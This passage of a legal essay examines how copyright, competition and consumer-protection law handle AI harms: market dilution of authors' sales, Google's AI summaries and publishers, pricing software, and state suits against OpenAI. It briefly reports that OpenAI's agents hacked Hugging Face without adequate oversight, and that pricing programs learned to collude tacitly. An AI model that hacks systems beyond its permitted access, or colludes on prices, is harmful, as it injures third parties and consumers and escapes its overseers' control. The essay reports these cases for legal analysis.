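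Meta's experience with licensing supports arguments on both sides. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses, but individual authors usually held the rights, no organization could license them collectively, and only one publisher quoted a price. Meta then found that LibGen, an online library of pirated books, contained most of what certain publishers could have licensed, and it abandoned its licensing efforts. Licensing was difficult, but a company that can take books for free also has little reason to help build a licensing market.

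The $5,800 loss falls under market dilution, the theory that large numbers of AI-made works harm the market for the works the AI was trained on, even though none of them is a copy. This loss is the largest part of Ruth's lost sales and has the least certain legal status. The $2,000 loss has nothing to do with AI, but in practice she would struggle to separate it from the rest.

### Bartz and Kadrey

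Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about dilution in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the company's Claude models on books was fair use. The writers suing Anthropic had complained that the models would produce an explosion of competing works. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining about "training schoolchildren to write well", and that copyright law is not concerned with this kind of displacement.

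Alsup ruled against Anthropic on a different point, holding that it was not fair use to download more than seven million pirated books to build a permanent library. That ruling led to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The authors had a strong claim because of how Anthropic had acquired their books, not because of any readers they had lost.

Two days later, in *Kadrey*, Judge Vince Chhabria called the comparison with schoolchildren "inapt". A child who learns to write well may produce a few books over a lifetime, whereas anyone can use a model to generate countless works with very little time or creativity. Legal Newsline quotes him as writing that no other use has "anything near the potential to flood the market" in this way. Because copyright exists to preserve the incentive to create, he thought training without permission would be illegal in most cases.

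Chhabria expected market dilution to hurt some books more than others. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would not. Typical romance and spy novels also seemed vulnerable. He was less sure about memoirs, since people read them because of who wrote them. AI might not hurt famous authors but might prevent "the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", as Publishers Weekly quotes him. If he is right, dilution mostly hurts authors like Ruth, while substitution by copies is a greater danger to J.K. Rowling.

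The thirteen authors still lost. They relied mainly on Llama's ability to repeat snippets of their books and on lost license fees, and Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". They had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or in their own request for a ruling. When they raised it later, they relied mainly on press reports about AI novels flooding Amazon, according to Mass Law Blog. Meta produced data showing that Llama's release had not affected sales of their books.

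Meta had the burden of proof, but once it produced evidence that the authors' sales were unharmed, they had to offer evidence that a jury could weigh against it. They lost because they lacked such evidence. Ruth could still sue Meta, because the ruling binds only those thirteen authors. Chhabria predicted that claimants with better evidence of market effects would often win. But other judges do not have to accept his view of dilution, which did not determine the outcome of this case, since Meta won.

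Chhabria was right that scale matters, but scale alone doesn't explain why lawful competition should count as harm. Ten thousand well-taught schoolchildren would also be free to compete. His stronger point is that the developer built the competing machine by copying the works it competes with. This raises the question of whether wrongful copying can make the resulting loss count as harm, when the same loss would be lawful if it had any other cause.

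The US Copyright Office had taken a position similar to Chhabria's the month before, in its May 2025 report on AI training. The Office warned that the speed and scale of AI output could dilute the market for works of the same kind, for example if thousands of AI-written romance novels displaced human ones. It noted that the statute refers to any "effect" on the potential market, but admitted that this was "uncharted territory". The report advises Congress and the courts but doesn't bind them. The White House dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared.

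### What the first appeals court decided

In September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia became the first US appeals court to rule on copyright and AI training. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos for it and took many of the memos' questions from Westlaw headnotes. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points, written by editors for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court that copying the 2,243 headnotes at issue was not fair use.

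Ross advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms switched. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court found market harm because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's market. The court also found the use "minimally transformative, at best", since both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law.

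The trial judge had also relied on lost license fees. He held that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2025), whether or not Thomson Reuters had itself used the data to train AI. On appeal, Thomson Reuters argued that such a market existed because Ross had asked for a license, been refused and then paid a third party. Ross replied that nobody else had ever used headnotes to train AI, Sterne Kessler reports.

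The case supports Ruth less than it first appears to. Ross's system was not generative, meaning that it wrote nothing of its own, and the court emphasized this, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The system was also meant to replace one specific product. A general-purpose chatbot can write spy novels, but it also translates letters and fixes computer code, and judges have found its purpose highly transformative.

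The case does help her in one way. Ross's search engine never showed users the headnotes, only public court opinions that anyone may copy. The court still counted Westlaw's loss, even though it came from a rival whose output copied nothing protected. That makes it harder to argue that the fourth factor covers only customers who receive the author's own expression. OpenAI could answer that the ruling depended on the two products' shared purpose, and courts in New York don't have to follow the Philadelphia court.

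### The OpenAI litigation in New York

Dilution may get its most thorough test in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is overseeing about a dozen consolidated suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The claimants include *The New York Times*, the Authors Guild and novelists such as George R.R. Martin. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers alone are asserting rights in 10.8 million works. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6.

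Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, reports that 29 of those briefs support the claimants, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and 8 support neither. At least 44 discuss dilution. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed on OpenAI's side, and took the counts from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that also filed on OpenAI's side. Stein had not ruled when Kang wrote on November 20.

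Supporters of the claimants want Stein to treat dilution as a result of the copying and not just as competition. The Association of American Publishers warns of books "built on the backs of their own works". Unions of actors and screenwriters quote an early OpenAI employee, who predicted that the better its models got, "the more worried genre fiction authors will become" about losing sales on Amazon. The prediction doesn't prove that anyone has lost sales, but it makes it awkward for OpenAI to call the harm fanciful.

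OpenAI's supporters reply that dilution is just ordinary competition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that if readers buy AI-assisted romances instead of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels, Quinn has no right to keep the new books off the market unless they infringe. Authors Alliance adds that a legal rule "does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it". For example, a company might copy thousands of romances to build software that teaches people to plot one. Its customers would write more romances, and under a broad dilution rule their success would count against the company.

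That objection is serious, but a court could limit the rule to uses that produce competing works on a very large scale. Fair use already depends on degree, and Chhabria relied on the difference in scale between AI training and every earlier use.

Sag's objection, that individual rights fit a collective harm badly, is harder to answer. If the developer had trained its model on 500,000 books but left out Ruth's ten, the model would write spy novels just as well and she would lose the same 2,900 readers. On that view, copying her books caused none of the $5,800 loss. But the same argument applies to every other author, and the model could hardly write novels if the developer had left out all of their books.

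Fair use partly solves this problem because judges ask what would happen if the conduct became widespread, so they can consider the effect of copying everyone's books at once. This helps them decide whether the copying was fair, but not how much of the loss to assign to the copying of Ruth's ten books. Sag himself accepts that indirect substitution of an author's expression may count in some circumstances.

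The federal government no longer clearly sides with authors. Rijo reports that a US government brief is among the 20 that OpenAI quotes in support of fair use, less than 18 months after the Copyright Office endorsed the market dilution theory.

### What researchers have measured

Dilution can reduce an author's sales only if readers accept AI-written books as substitutes. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested this in 2025. They asked writers with graduate training in creative writing, and three AI models, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written which.

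When the researchers only prompted the models, experts strongly preferred the human writers, while ordinary readers had mixed views. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, the experts preferred the AI's writing. The odds ratio in its favor was 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style and 1.87 for writing quality, where 1 would mean no preference. The extra training and writing cost a median of $81 per author.

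Those results are bad news for Ruth if someone trains a model specifically on her novels. They also suggest that developers who train such models face the most legal risk, because Chhabria wrote in a footnote that training a model to produce competing works could be less transformative than training a general-purpose one. But the study shows only that a substitute is possible, not that one has taken anyone's sales. A reader who likes 450 words might not finish a 400-page novel, and the readers in the experiment weren't spending their own money.

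The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new titles on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025. Readers used the average new book less than before, although some books below the very top of their categories did better than their predecessors. These findings confirm that new books flooded the market and suggest that readers gained a little from it. They don't show how many sales established authors lost, and most of the extra titles may have sold almost nothing.

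AI-made music makes up a much larger share of uploads than of listening. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, about a third of all new uploads. These tracks accounted for about 0.5% of streams, and Deezer thought that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. Tracks that few people listen to take little income from musicians directly, although they could make new human musicians harder to find.

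The evidence of displacement is clearer for stock images. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied an online marketplace that began to accept AI-made images. The number of images for sale rose sharply and buyers benefited, but the AI-made images crowded out those made without AI. The same may not happen with novels, because readers often care who wrote a novel, while buyers of a generic picture of an office meeting rarely care who made it.

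In a University of Cambridge survey published in November 2025, 39% of 258 British novelists said that AI had already reduced their income. Novelists know what they earn in royalties, but they can't tell why a reader didn't buy a book, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Meta's sales data in *Kadrey* may instead understate the harm. Most of the plaintiffs were well-known authors, whom Chhabria expected dilution to hurt least, and the Llama models were far weaker than today's.

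Ruth would need to compare spy novels with another kind of book. If sales of spy novels fell 40% while sales of memoirs fell 10%, the difference of 30 percentage points would suggest that she lost about 3,000 sales a year to AI, 2,900 to AI-written novels and 100 to copies. An opposing expert would say that spy novels went out of fashion. If Ruth wanted damages for the lost sales themselves, she would also have to show how many of the competing books came from the defendant's model. This evidence would be expensive for one novelist but not for a class of thousands, and similar comparisons are routine in competition cases.

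### Creators whom dilution leaves out

A writer can't sue for market dilution alone. Dilution only counts against a fair use defense, so Ruth must first show that the developer copied her books. A novelist who publishes her first spy novel after the developer has finished collecting its training data faces the same competition from AI-generated books, and probably suffers more from it because she has no loyal readers. But she has no claim, because the developer didn't copy her book. The next Agatha Christie, whom Chhabria worried about, would usually be in this position.

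A developer could also avoid liability without reducing the number of AI-written books on the market. Suppose it trains a new model only on books whose copyright has expired and modern books it has licensed. If this model writes spy novels as well as the first one did, Ruth loses the same 2,900 readers and has no copyright claim. Only the authors who sold licenses would be paid, even though others might lose more.

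Many creative workers don't own the rights in their work. A newspaper normally owns the articles its staff journalists write, so it receives any damages or license fees. An audiobook narrator who loses work to a synthetic voice can't use copyright to protect the sound of her own voice, although some states protect it under other laws. American authors must also register their works before they can sue. Anthropic's settlement covered only about 480,000 works because it excluded unregistered books, duplicates and other ineligible files.

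Even if Ruth wins, the amount she receives may depend little on how much dilution reduced her sales. Statutory damages normally start at $750 per work, so if she registered her ten novels in time, she would get at least $7,500, whether she had lost 2,900 readers to AI or none. Chhabria expected developers that lost in court to keep their models and pay for licenses. A license would give Ruth some income but allow the competition to continue. An infringement suit can't compensate creators whose work nobody copied, so paying every affected creator would require another measure, such as a levy on AI companies.

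### How other countries frame the harm

European Union law has no general fair use defense. A 2019 directive permits automated analysis of works to which the user has lawful access, unless the owner has opted out. A European court therefore asks first whether Ruth opted out and how the developer obtained her books. How many readers she lost could also matter, because exceptions to copyright must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. An author could try to argue dilution under that test.

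The leading European rulings have instead been about copying. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that a model that has memorized lyrics contains a copy of them, and that copyright law's exception for automated analysis doesn't cover that copy. This reasoning would help Ruth with the 100 readers who got her text from a chatbot, but not with the other 2,900.

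The same month, by contrast, the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of the Getty Images photographs it was trained on, because the model didn't store them. Getty had also sued over the training itself, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A developer may thus escape British law on training by doing it abroad, whatever the effect on British photographers.

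Japan has considered dilution most directly. Its copyright law allows the use of works for data analysis unless this would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In guidance published in 2024, the Agency for Cultural Affairs accepted that a mass of AI output in a similar style might take demand away from a particular creator's work. It concluded that this is not unreasonable harm if the output shares only the creator's style or ideas, not her expression. The guidance doesn't bind Japanese courts, but under it the $5,800 loss would not count as unreasonable harm.

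## Competition law: losses to rivals and suppliers

Ruth, the spy novelist, has no copyright claim for the readers she loses to books that copy nothing of hers. Publishers that lose readers to Google's AI summaries have tried competition law instead. But competition law encourages firms to take customers from one another, so a claimant must show more than that it lost money to a powerful rival.

### Losses that come from competition itself

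The leading case is *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977). Brunswick made bowling equipment and sold it to bowling centers on credit. When the bowling boom ended in the early 1960s, many centers stopped paying, so Brunswick took over more than 200 of them and kept most open. Three rival centers sued, arguing that the takeovers broke merger law because such a large company could overwhelm small local operators. As damages, they claimed the extra profit they would have made if the failing centers had closed.

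A jury awarded the claimants about $2.4 million, which the trial judge tripled, as US competition law requires when a private claimant wins damages. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they could not recover this money even if the takeovers were illegal. They had lost profits because they faced more competition than they had hoped for, and they would have lost just as much if a small local firm had rescued the same centers. The Court repeated an earlier statement that these laws exist for "the protection of competition, not competitors". The claimants' lost profits were therefore not antitrust injury, because they didn't result from whatever made the takeovers illegal.

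A rival can still sue if illegal conduct shuts it out. Suppose the company behind the pharmacy's chatbot dominates the market for advice about medicines, and it illegally pays websites not to list human advisers like Daniel. He loses $50,000 a year from callers who prefer the chatbot and $10,000 from callers who can no longer find him. Only the $10,000 is antitrust injury. If he could prove that figure, he would receive $30,000, because antitrust damages are tripled.

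A claimant must also have suffered the harm fairly directly. In *Associated General Contractors v. Carpenters* (1983), carpenters' unions accused an association of building contractors of pressing landowners and other builders to hire nonunion firms. The Supreme Court held that the unions could not bring the claim. They neither bought nor sold in the market that the pressure had distorted, their losses were hard to calculate, and the unionized building firms that had lost contracts had been harmed more directly. Judges still weigh these factors together.

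The requirement has exceptions. A year earlier, in *Blue Shield v. McCready*, the Court had let a patient sue over an alleged plot between her health insurer and psychiatrists to take business from psychologists. The insurer refused to pay her psychologist's bills, so she had to pay them herself. Although she was not the target, the insurer had used her loss to hurt the psychologists.

### Why the newspapers were in the wrong market

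The publishers in *Helena* had to connect their losses to the search market, where Judge Mehta had already found that Google had an illegal monopoly. They tried to do this in two ways, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

The publishers argued that they were Google's suppliers, because Google needs their stories to make its search results worth reading. Mehta agreed that "news makes search better", as Tobitt quotes him. But he held that the publishers' lost profits, higher costs and missing license fees were not antitrust injury, because they were "experienced in another market", online news.

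The publishers also argued that they were Google's customers, buying visits from it and paying with their stories. Mehta thought this contradicted their claim to be suppliers, since the visits would be both what they bought and what they were paid. That objection is not very convincing, because in a barter each side both buys and sells. His stronger reason was that Google doesn't charge for ordinary search results, and that publishers merely put their pages online and hope people click.

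The ruling on suppliers seems rather strict, because anyone who sells to a monopolist suffers the loss in their own business. In 2000 a federal appeals court let California dairy farmers sue cheese makers that had allegedly conspired to push down the price of milk, although the farmers' losses were also in their own business. But the farmers had been paid a price they could say was too low, whereas the newspapers had never sold their stories to Google for money, and much of their loss came from readers who no longer visited their sites.

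The publishers also accused Google of tying, which means refusing to supply one product unless the customer takes another. They said Google would send them visits only if they supplied their stories. But under that arrangement Google, not the publishers, acquires the second product, and Mehta wrote that "coercive or not, this is simply not a tying arrangement" (quoted by Tobitt). When the publishers changed the second product to AI Overviews, he held that the summaries are part of Google's search engine. He suggested in a footnote that Google's Gemini chatbot might be a separate product, but publishers don't purchase Gemini either.

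Their challenge to Google's old acquisitions failed because it came too late. Google bought DeepMind, an AI company, in 2014, and the time limit for suing over a merger is four years. Mehta wrote that this purchase and two others "may very well have been anticompetitive", according to PPC Land, but that the claims were stale. The time limit for DeepMind ran out in 2018, before any newspaper had lost readers to AI summaries. A private claimant can therefore lose the right to challenge a merger before the AI that harms it exists.

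### What the judge decided about Chegg and Penske

Chegg and Penske's main claim was reciprocal dealing, in which a company with market power deals with a firm only if the firm gives it something in return. They said Google had used its power over search to force publishers to trade content for visits. This theory helps publishers because they suffer the loss in the trade itself, by giving up content for too little.

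Penske Media Corporation's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Amended Complaint* (2026) lists two separate harms, underpayment for Penske's content and revenue lost because fewer readers came from search. It argues that Penske is both a supplier of content and a buyer of visits. It relies on *McCready* as a fallback, presumably because Google allegedly used publishers' content to strengthen its position against rivals. Google replied that a fall in clicks isn't harm to competition. It called the suit an attempt to protect an old business model from AI, according to The Fashion Law's *Google Says AI Overviews Aren't Anticompetitive in Bid to Dismiss PMC Suit*.

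In a 41-page opinion of September 30, 2026, Mehta dismissed the suits because the companies had not alleged facts that would amount to the violations they named. He expressed sympathy for publishers but did not find that Google's summaries had caused any particular loss. Penske had pointed to years in which Google used Penske's pages and sent it readers in return. Mehta held that this "historical course of dealing" did not imply an agreement, as The A.V. Club's *Judge tosses out antitrust lawsuits against Google* reports.

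The tying claims failed for a related reason, according to *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (Singh, 2026). Google doesn't promise publishers any particular number of visits, so Mehta found that it wasn't making those visits conditional on anything. Penske's claim that Google tied AI Overviews to search failed because he again treated the two as one product.

These claims therefore failed over Google's conduct, whereas the *Helena* publishers' search claim failed because their loss was outside the search market. A publisher planning another suit can't change which market its losses fall in, but it might describe Google's conduct better. Abu-Fadel noted in October that Chegg and Penske could appeal.

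### A claim against Google as a buyer

Singh suggests treating Google as a powerful buyer of content. On this theory, Google acquires a publisher's pages both to list them in search results and to train and inform its AI. A publisher can block other AI developers without losing visits from search, but it would lose visits if it blocked Google, which handles 89.2% of search queries. Google can therefore use its power over the listing to get the AI rights without paying for them.

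US law recognizes underpayment by a powerful buyer as a harm. In 2022 a federal judge blocked the publisher Penguin Random House from buying its rival Simon & Schuster, mainly because writers of likely bestsellers would have received smaller advances. The government didn't have to show that readers would pay more for books.

The publishers would need evidence of what their content would fetch if Google had no such power. Other AI companies have signed licenses with publishers, and Google has reportedly begun a pilot that pays about 100 of them, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). A price Google sets in its own pilot may still be below the competitive price.

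Even a successful claim might cover only a small part of what a newspaper has lost. Suppose it loses $300,000 a year in advertising because readers stop at the summaries. If AI developers in a competitive market would pay $50,000 for its stories, it has been underpaid by only that amount. The newspaper might argue that it would have kept those readers if it had been free to keep its stories out of the summaries. But most of them would have left anyway if Google could summarize the same news from other sources.

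The total loss is also uncertain. Singh cites estimates that AI Overviews have cut the visits publishers get from search by around 25%, or by around 50% for some publishers and types of search. The Pew Research Center tracked about 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to those without one. That comparison probably overstates the effect somewhat, because summaries appear more often for simple questions, for which people may not have clicked on a result anyway.

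Singh thinks the government should bring this case because it is better equipped for a new theory of this size. But any such case would probably rely on Mehta's 2024 ruling for the government, which Google has appealed. The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21.

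### The European investigation

In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, opened an investigation into much the same conduct. It is examining whether Google pays publishers properly for the content it uses in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, and whether publishers can refuse that use without losing their place in search. The investigation also covers YouTube, where creators must let Google use their videos while YouTube's rules bar rival AI developers from using them.

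The publishers' complaint is easier to describe as a violation under the EU treaty, which forbids a dominant company to impose "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions". Exploiting a supplier can therefore be illegal in itself. In the United States, the Supreme Court said in 2004 that a company may charge monopoly prices if it got its monopoly lawfully. An American claimant normally has to show that the company excluded rivals or made an illegal agreement.

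The Commission must still prove that Google is dominant and that its terms are unfair, which is difficult when there is no established price for AI use of news. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but the fine doesn't go to publishers. An order letting them opt out would help them more. The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google’s AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026) reported in April that European regulators were looking at opt-outs, and Britain's competition authority had proposed one in January. A publisher that wanted compensation would have to sue in a national court, where a final Commission decision would prove the violation but not the amount lost.

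An opt-out has the same weakness as the license fee in the newspaper example. One newspaper can withdraw its stories, but it won't win its readers back if Google can summarize a competitor's version. If most newspapers withdrew together to force a payment, they might break competition law themselves.

### The suit over an agreement to slow AI down

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on behalf of all paying subscribers to those services, according to Fortune. They say the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on September 12, that will leave subscribers with less AI. That day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

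The subscribers' harm fits the doctrine easily, because they are customers in the market where the companies compete and they complain that progress will be "slower than competition would otherwise produce". They will probably find it harder to prove an agreement, since companies may independently support the same idea, and four public statements in one day don't necessarily commit anyone to anything. The subscribers also have to show that development slowed, which was hard to do six days after the essay appeared.

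Nick Rowley, their lead lawyer, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. But competition law does not obviously cover that harm, so the suit is about the value of subscriptions.

In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the country's main carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that would reduce pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. Farmers then sued, saying that the resulting smog had damaged their crops. A federal appeals court rejected their claim for damages in 1973 because they were not part of the market in which the carmakers had allegedly stopped competing. A car buyer who got a worse car would have been much closer to that market.

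People endangered by AI are in a weaker position than the farmers, whose loss came from an alleged failure to compete. Someone who thinks AI companies are racing too fast is complaining about too much competition, and no court applying these laws could order the companies to compete less.

### Whether safety would excuse the agreement

Courts have been unreceptive to the argument that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price. It argued that low bids would lead to careless design and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that it couldn't consider this defense, because Congress had decided in favor of competition and judges could not ask "whether competition is good or bad".

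The AI companies would need to argue that their agreement improves competition. They could say, for example, that business customers might buy more AI if every developer ran the same safety tests. This argument is fairly strong for shared tests and warnings about newly found dangers, since courts often accept common safety standards if the process for setting them is fair. It is weak for a promise not to release a better model before a certain date, which some courts might treat as automatically illegal, whatever the justification.

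If AI developers agreed to slow development, judges would probably give little weight to benefits for outsiders, because in these cases they look mainly at the market the agreement affects. For example, slower development might reduce the risk of an engineered pandemic, but most of the people it protected would not be subscribers. This result is uncomfortable if the danger is real, since a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to the others.

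Companies can avoid much of the problem by involving the government. Competitors can lawfully ask officials for regulation, even together, and Congress can exempt an agreement from competition law. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work, Fortune reports. The subscribers say they don't object to the companies seeking an exemption. But President Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI.

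### Software that sets prices

Competition law works best against AI that helps sellers overcharge. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it private rent and vacancy data, which it used to advise all of them. A landlord who raises the rent by $100 normally risks losing tenants to the building next door. That risk shrinks if the landlord next door gets the same advice from the software.

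White House economists estimated in December 2024 that rent-setting software cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month. A tenant who overpays because landlords have stopped competing has suffered a classic antitrust injury. By October 2025, landlords had agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle tenants' claims. RealPage agreed in November 2025 to settle with the Justice Department, without paying a fine or admitting wrongdoing. It accepted limits on its use of competing landlords' private data, including a ban on training its software on such data less than a year old.

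Suits of this kind depend on proof of an unlawful agreement. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The software did not share one hotel's confidential data with another. The court held that competitors don't restrain trade merely by each choosing to buy the same tool.

The difficulty is greater if nobody coordinates the software. In a 2020 study, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that cut its price, without exchanging messages. Another group of economists inferred from price patterns which German gas stations had adopted pricing software. Where two local rivals both appeared to have adopted it, their margins rose by more than a quarter.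 Customers of companies that use such programs may overpay, as tenants whose landlords used RealPage's software allegedly did, but they have no federal claim if the companies made no agreement.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts could use the goals an AI system pursues as evidence of what the people responsible for it intended, and its predictions as evidence of what they could foresee. One of Mukherjee and Chang's examples is price-fixing by algorithms. The approach could expose a company that had designed its software to follow rivals' prices upward. It would help less where each company had told its software only to maximize profit, because that is a lawful aim.

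Some states have changed their laws to address pricing software. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents among competing owners. A broader California law, in effect since January 2026, covers pricing software in any industry if two or more firms use it and it draws on competitors' data. The law forbids using such software as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into following the software's recommendations. It also lets a claimant get past the first stage of a suit without alleging facts that rule out independent decisions. Neither state's law clearly covers separate programs that learn to avoid competing with one another.

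### Employers that share a wage-setting tool

The same rules protect people who sell their labor. If hospitals in a city sent their pay data to one AI system and agreed to follow its recommendations, nurses who earned less as a result would have suffered antitrust injury. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let an employee sue 14 oil companies that had allegedly held down salaries by exchanging detailed pay data through a consultant. Replacing the consultant with software shouldn't change the result. California's new law expressly covers pay by defining price to include what a firm pays employees and contractors.

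Proof is again the main obstacle, because workers rarely know which software set their pay or whose data it used. A hospital that uses AI to find the lowest salary each nurse will accept generally doesn't violate competition law if it doesn't share data or make agreements with other employers. A hospital that decides on its own to replace some staff with AI generally doesn't violate it either.

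## Consumer protection and suits by governments

Consumer-protection law doesn't help nurses whom a hospital replaces with AI either, because they weren't buying anything. But for people who buy or use an AI product, it can cover losses that tort and competition law don't cover. A government often brings the case, so it doesn't require a victim who has lost enough to sue.

### Deception and unfairness

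The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and every state has a similar law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone lost money. In 2025 it settled with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool was right only 53% of the time on ordinary writing.

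A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A practice can be unfair without being deceptive. In 1984 the FTC found that International Harvester had not deceived farmers but had acted unfairly by not properly warning them that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors when they loosened the fuel cap.

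An injury can be substantial even if each consumer loses very little. Orkin, a pest-control company, promised customers that their annual fee would never rise, then raised it for 207,000 of them. It collected more than $7 million extra, about $34 per customer, and in 1988 a federal appeals court agreed that this was a substantial injury. By the same reasoning, the chatbot company that overcharges each subscriber $2 has caused a substantial injury. Of the four bodies of law, consumer-protection law is therefore the most open to diffuse harm, which is harm spread over so many people that each one's share is small or hard to trace.

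Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, and they don't necessarily get their money back when the FTC wins a case. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the FTC's main power to seek court orders doesn't let it obtain refunds. The agency usually has to go through a slower internal procedure before it can seek them. Many state laws offer stronger remedies, which is one reason the states have led the cases against OpenAI.

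### What the two tests leave out

The FTC announced in 1980 that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so it would not ban an advertisement just because some viewers found it offensive. But it said such harm could count in extreme cases, and in 2007 a federal judge counted as an injury the distress of people whom stalkers and others had harassed after a website sold their phone records. A teenager who becomes suicidal after months of talking to a chatbot has suffered an injury to health, which clearly counts. One who only feels lonelier probably hasn't suffered enough harm under the 1980 policy.

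The same policy excludes speculative harm, though a significant risk of concrete harm can count. Where the FTC draws that line depends partly on who runs it. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it canceled the order. An FTC official objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". An agency that takes this view is unlikely to call a new model unfair because of what it might do later.

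The victims must be consumers, but they don't have to be the company's own customers. Neovi ran a website where people could create checks, and it didn't properly verify that they owned the bank accounts. Fraudsters used the site to draw on strangers' accounts, and a federal appeals court held in 2010 that Neovi had treated those strangers unfairly. That precedent would help people if criminals used an AI tool to rob them, but it wouldn't help Daniel, the pharmacist whose callers moved to a chatbot, because he lost money as a seller. A separate federal law, the Lanham Act, would let him sue if the chatbot's company had drawn his callers away with false advertising, but not if they left only because the chatbot was cheaper.

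State officials are testing how much consumer law covers. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to Sam Altman that his company had released an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that the attorneys general thought OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Alabama then issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Hugging Face wasn't buying anything from OpenAI in this incident, so a consumer claim would more naturally concern the people whose data the agents reached, or what OpenAI had told the public about its safety.

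Benefits to other people can also excuse a harm. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot puts 100 people like Ana in hospital each year, at a cost of $15,000 each, and saves 10,000 others a $200 visit to the doctor. The benefits are $2 million and the harm is $1.5 million, so offering the chatbot passes the test, and the 100 injured people get nothing under it. The result changes if the government challenges only the failure to check for drug interactions. If a $100,000 check would prevent 90 of the injuries, leaving it out saves the pharmacy $100,000 and costs patients $1.35 million. A government therefore has a stronger case against a missing safeguard than against the whole product.

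### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, nearly all against both the company and Altman personally. Four rely on the state's consumer law: unfair practices, unconscionable practices (grossly one-sided terms that consumers have no real choice about), deception, and the collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent. Five are tort claims: negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, and fraudulent misrepresentation. The tenth is public nuisance.

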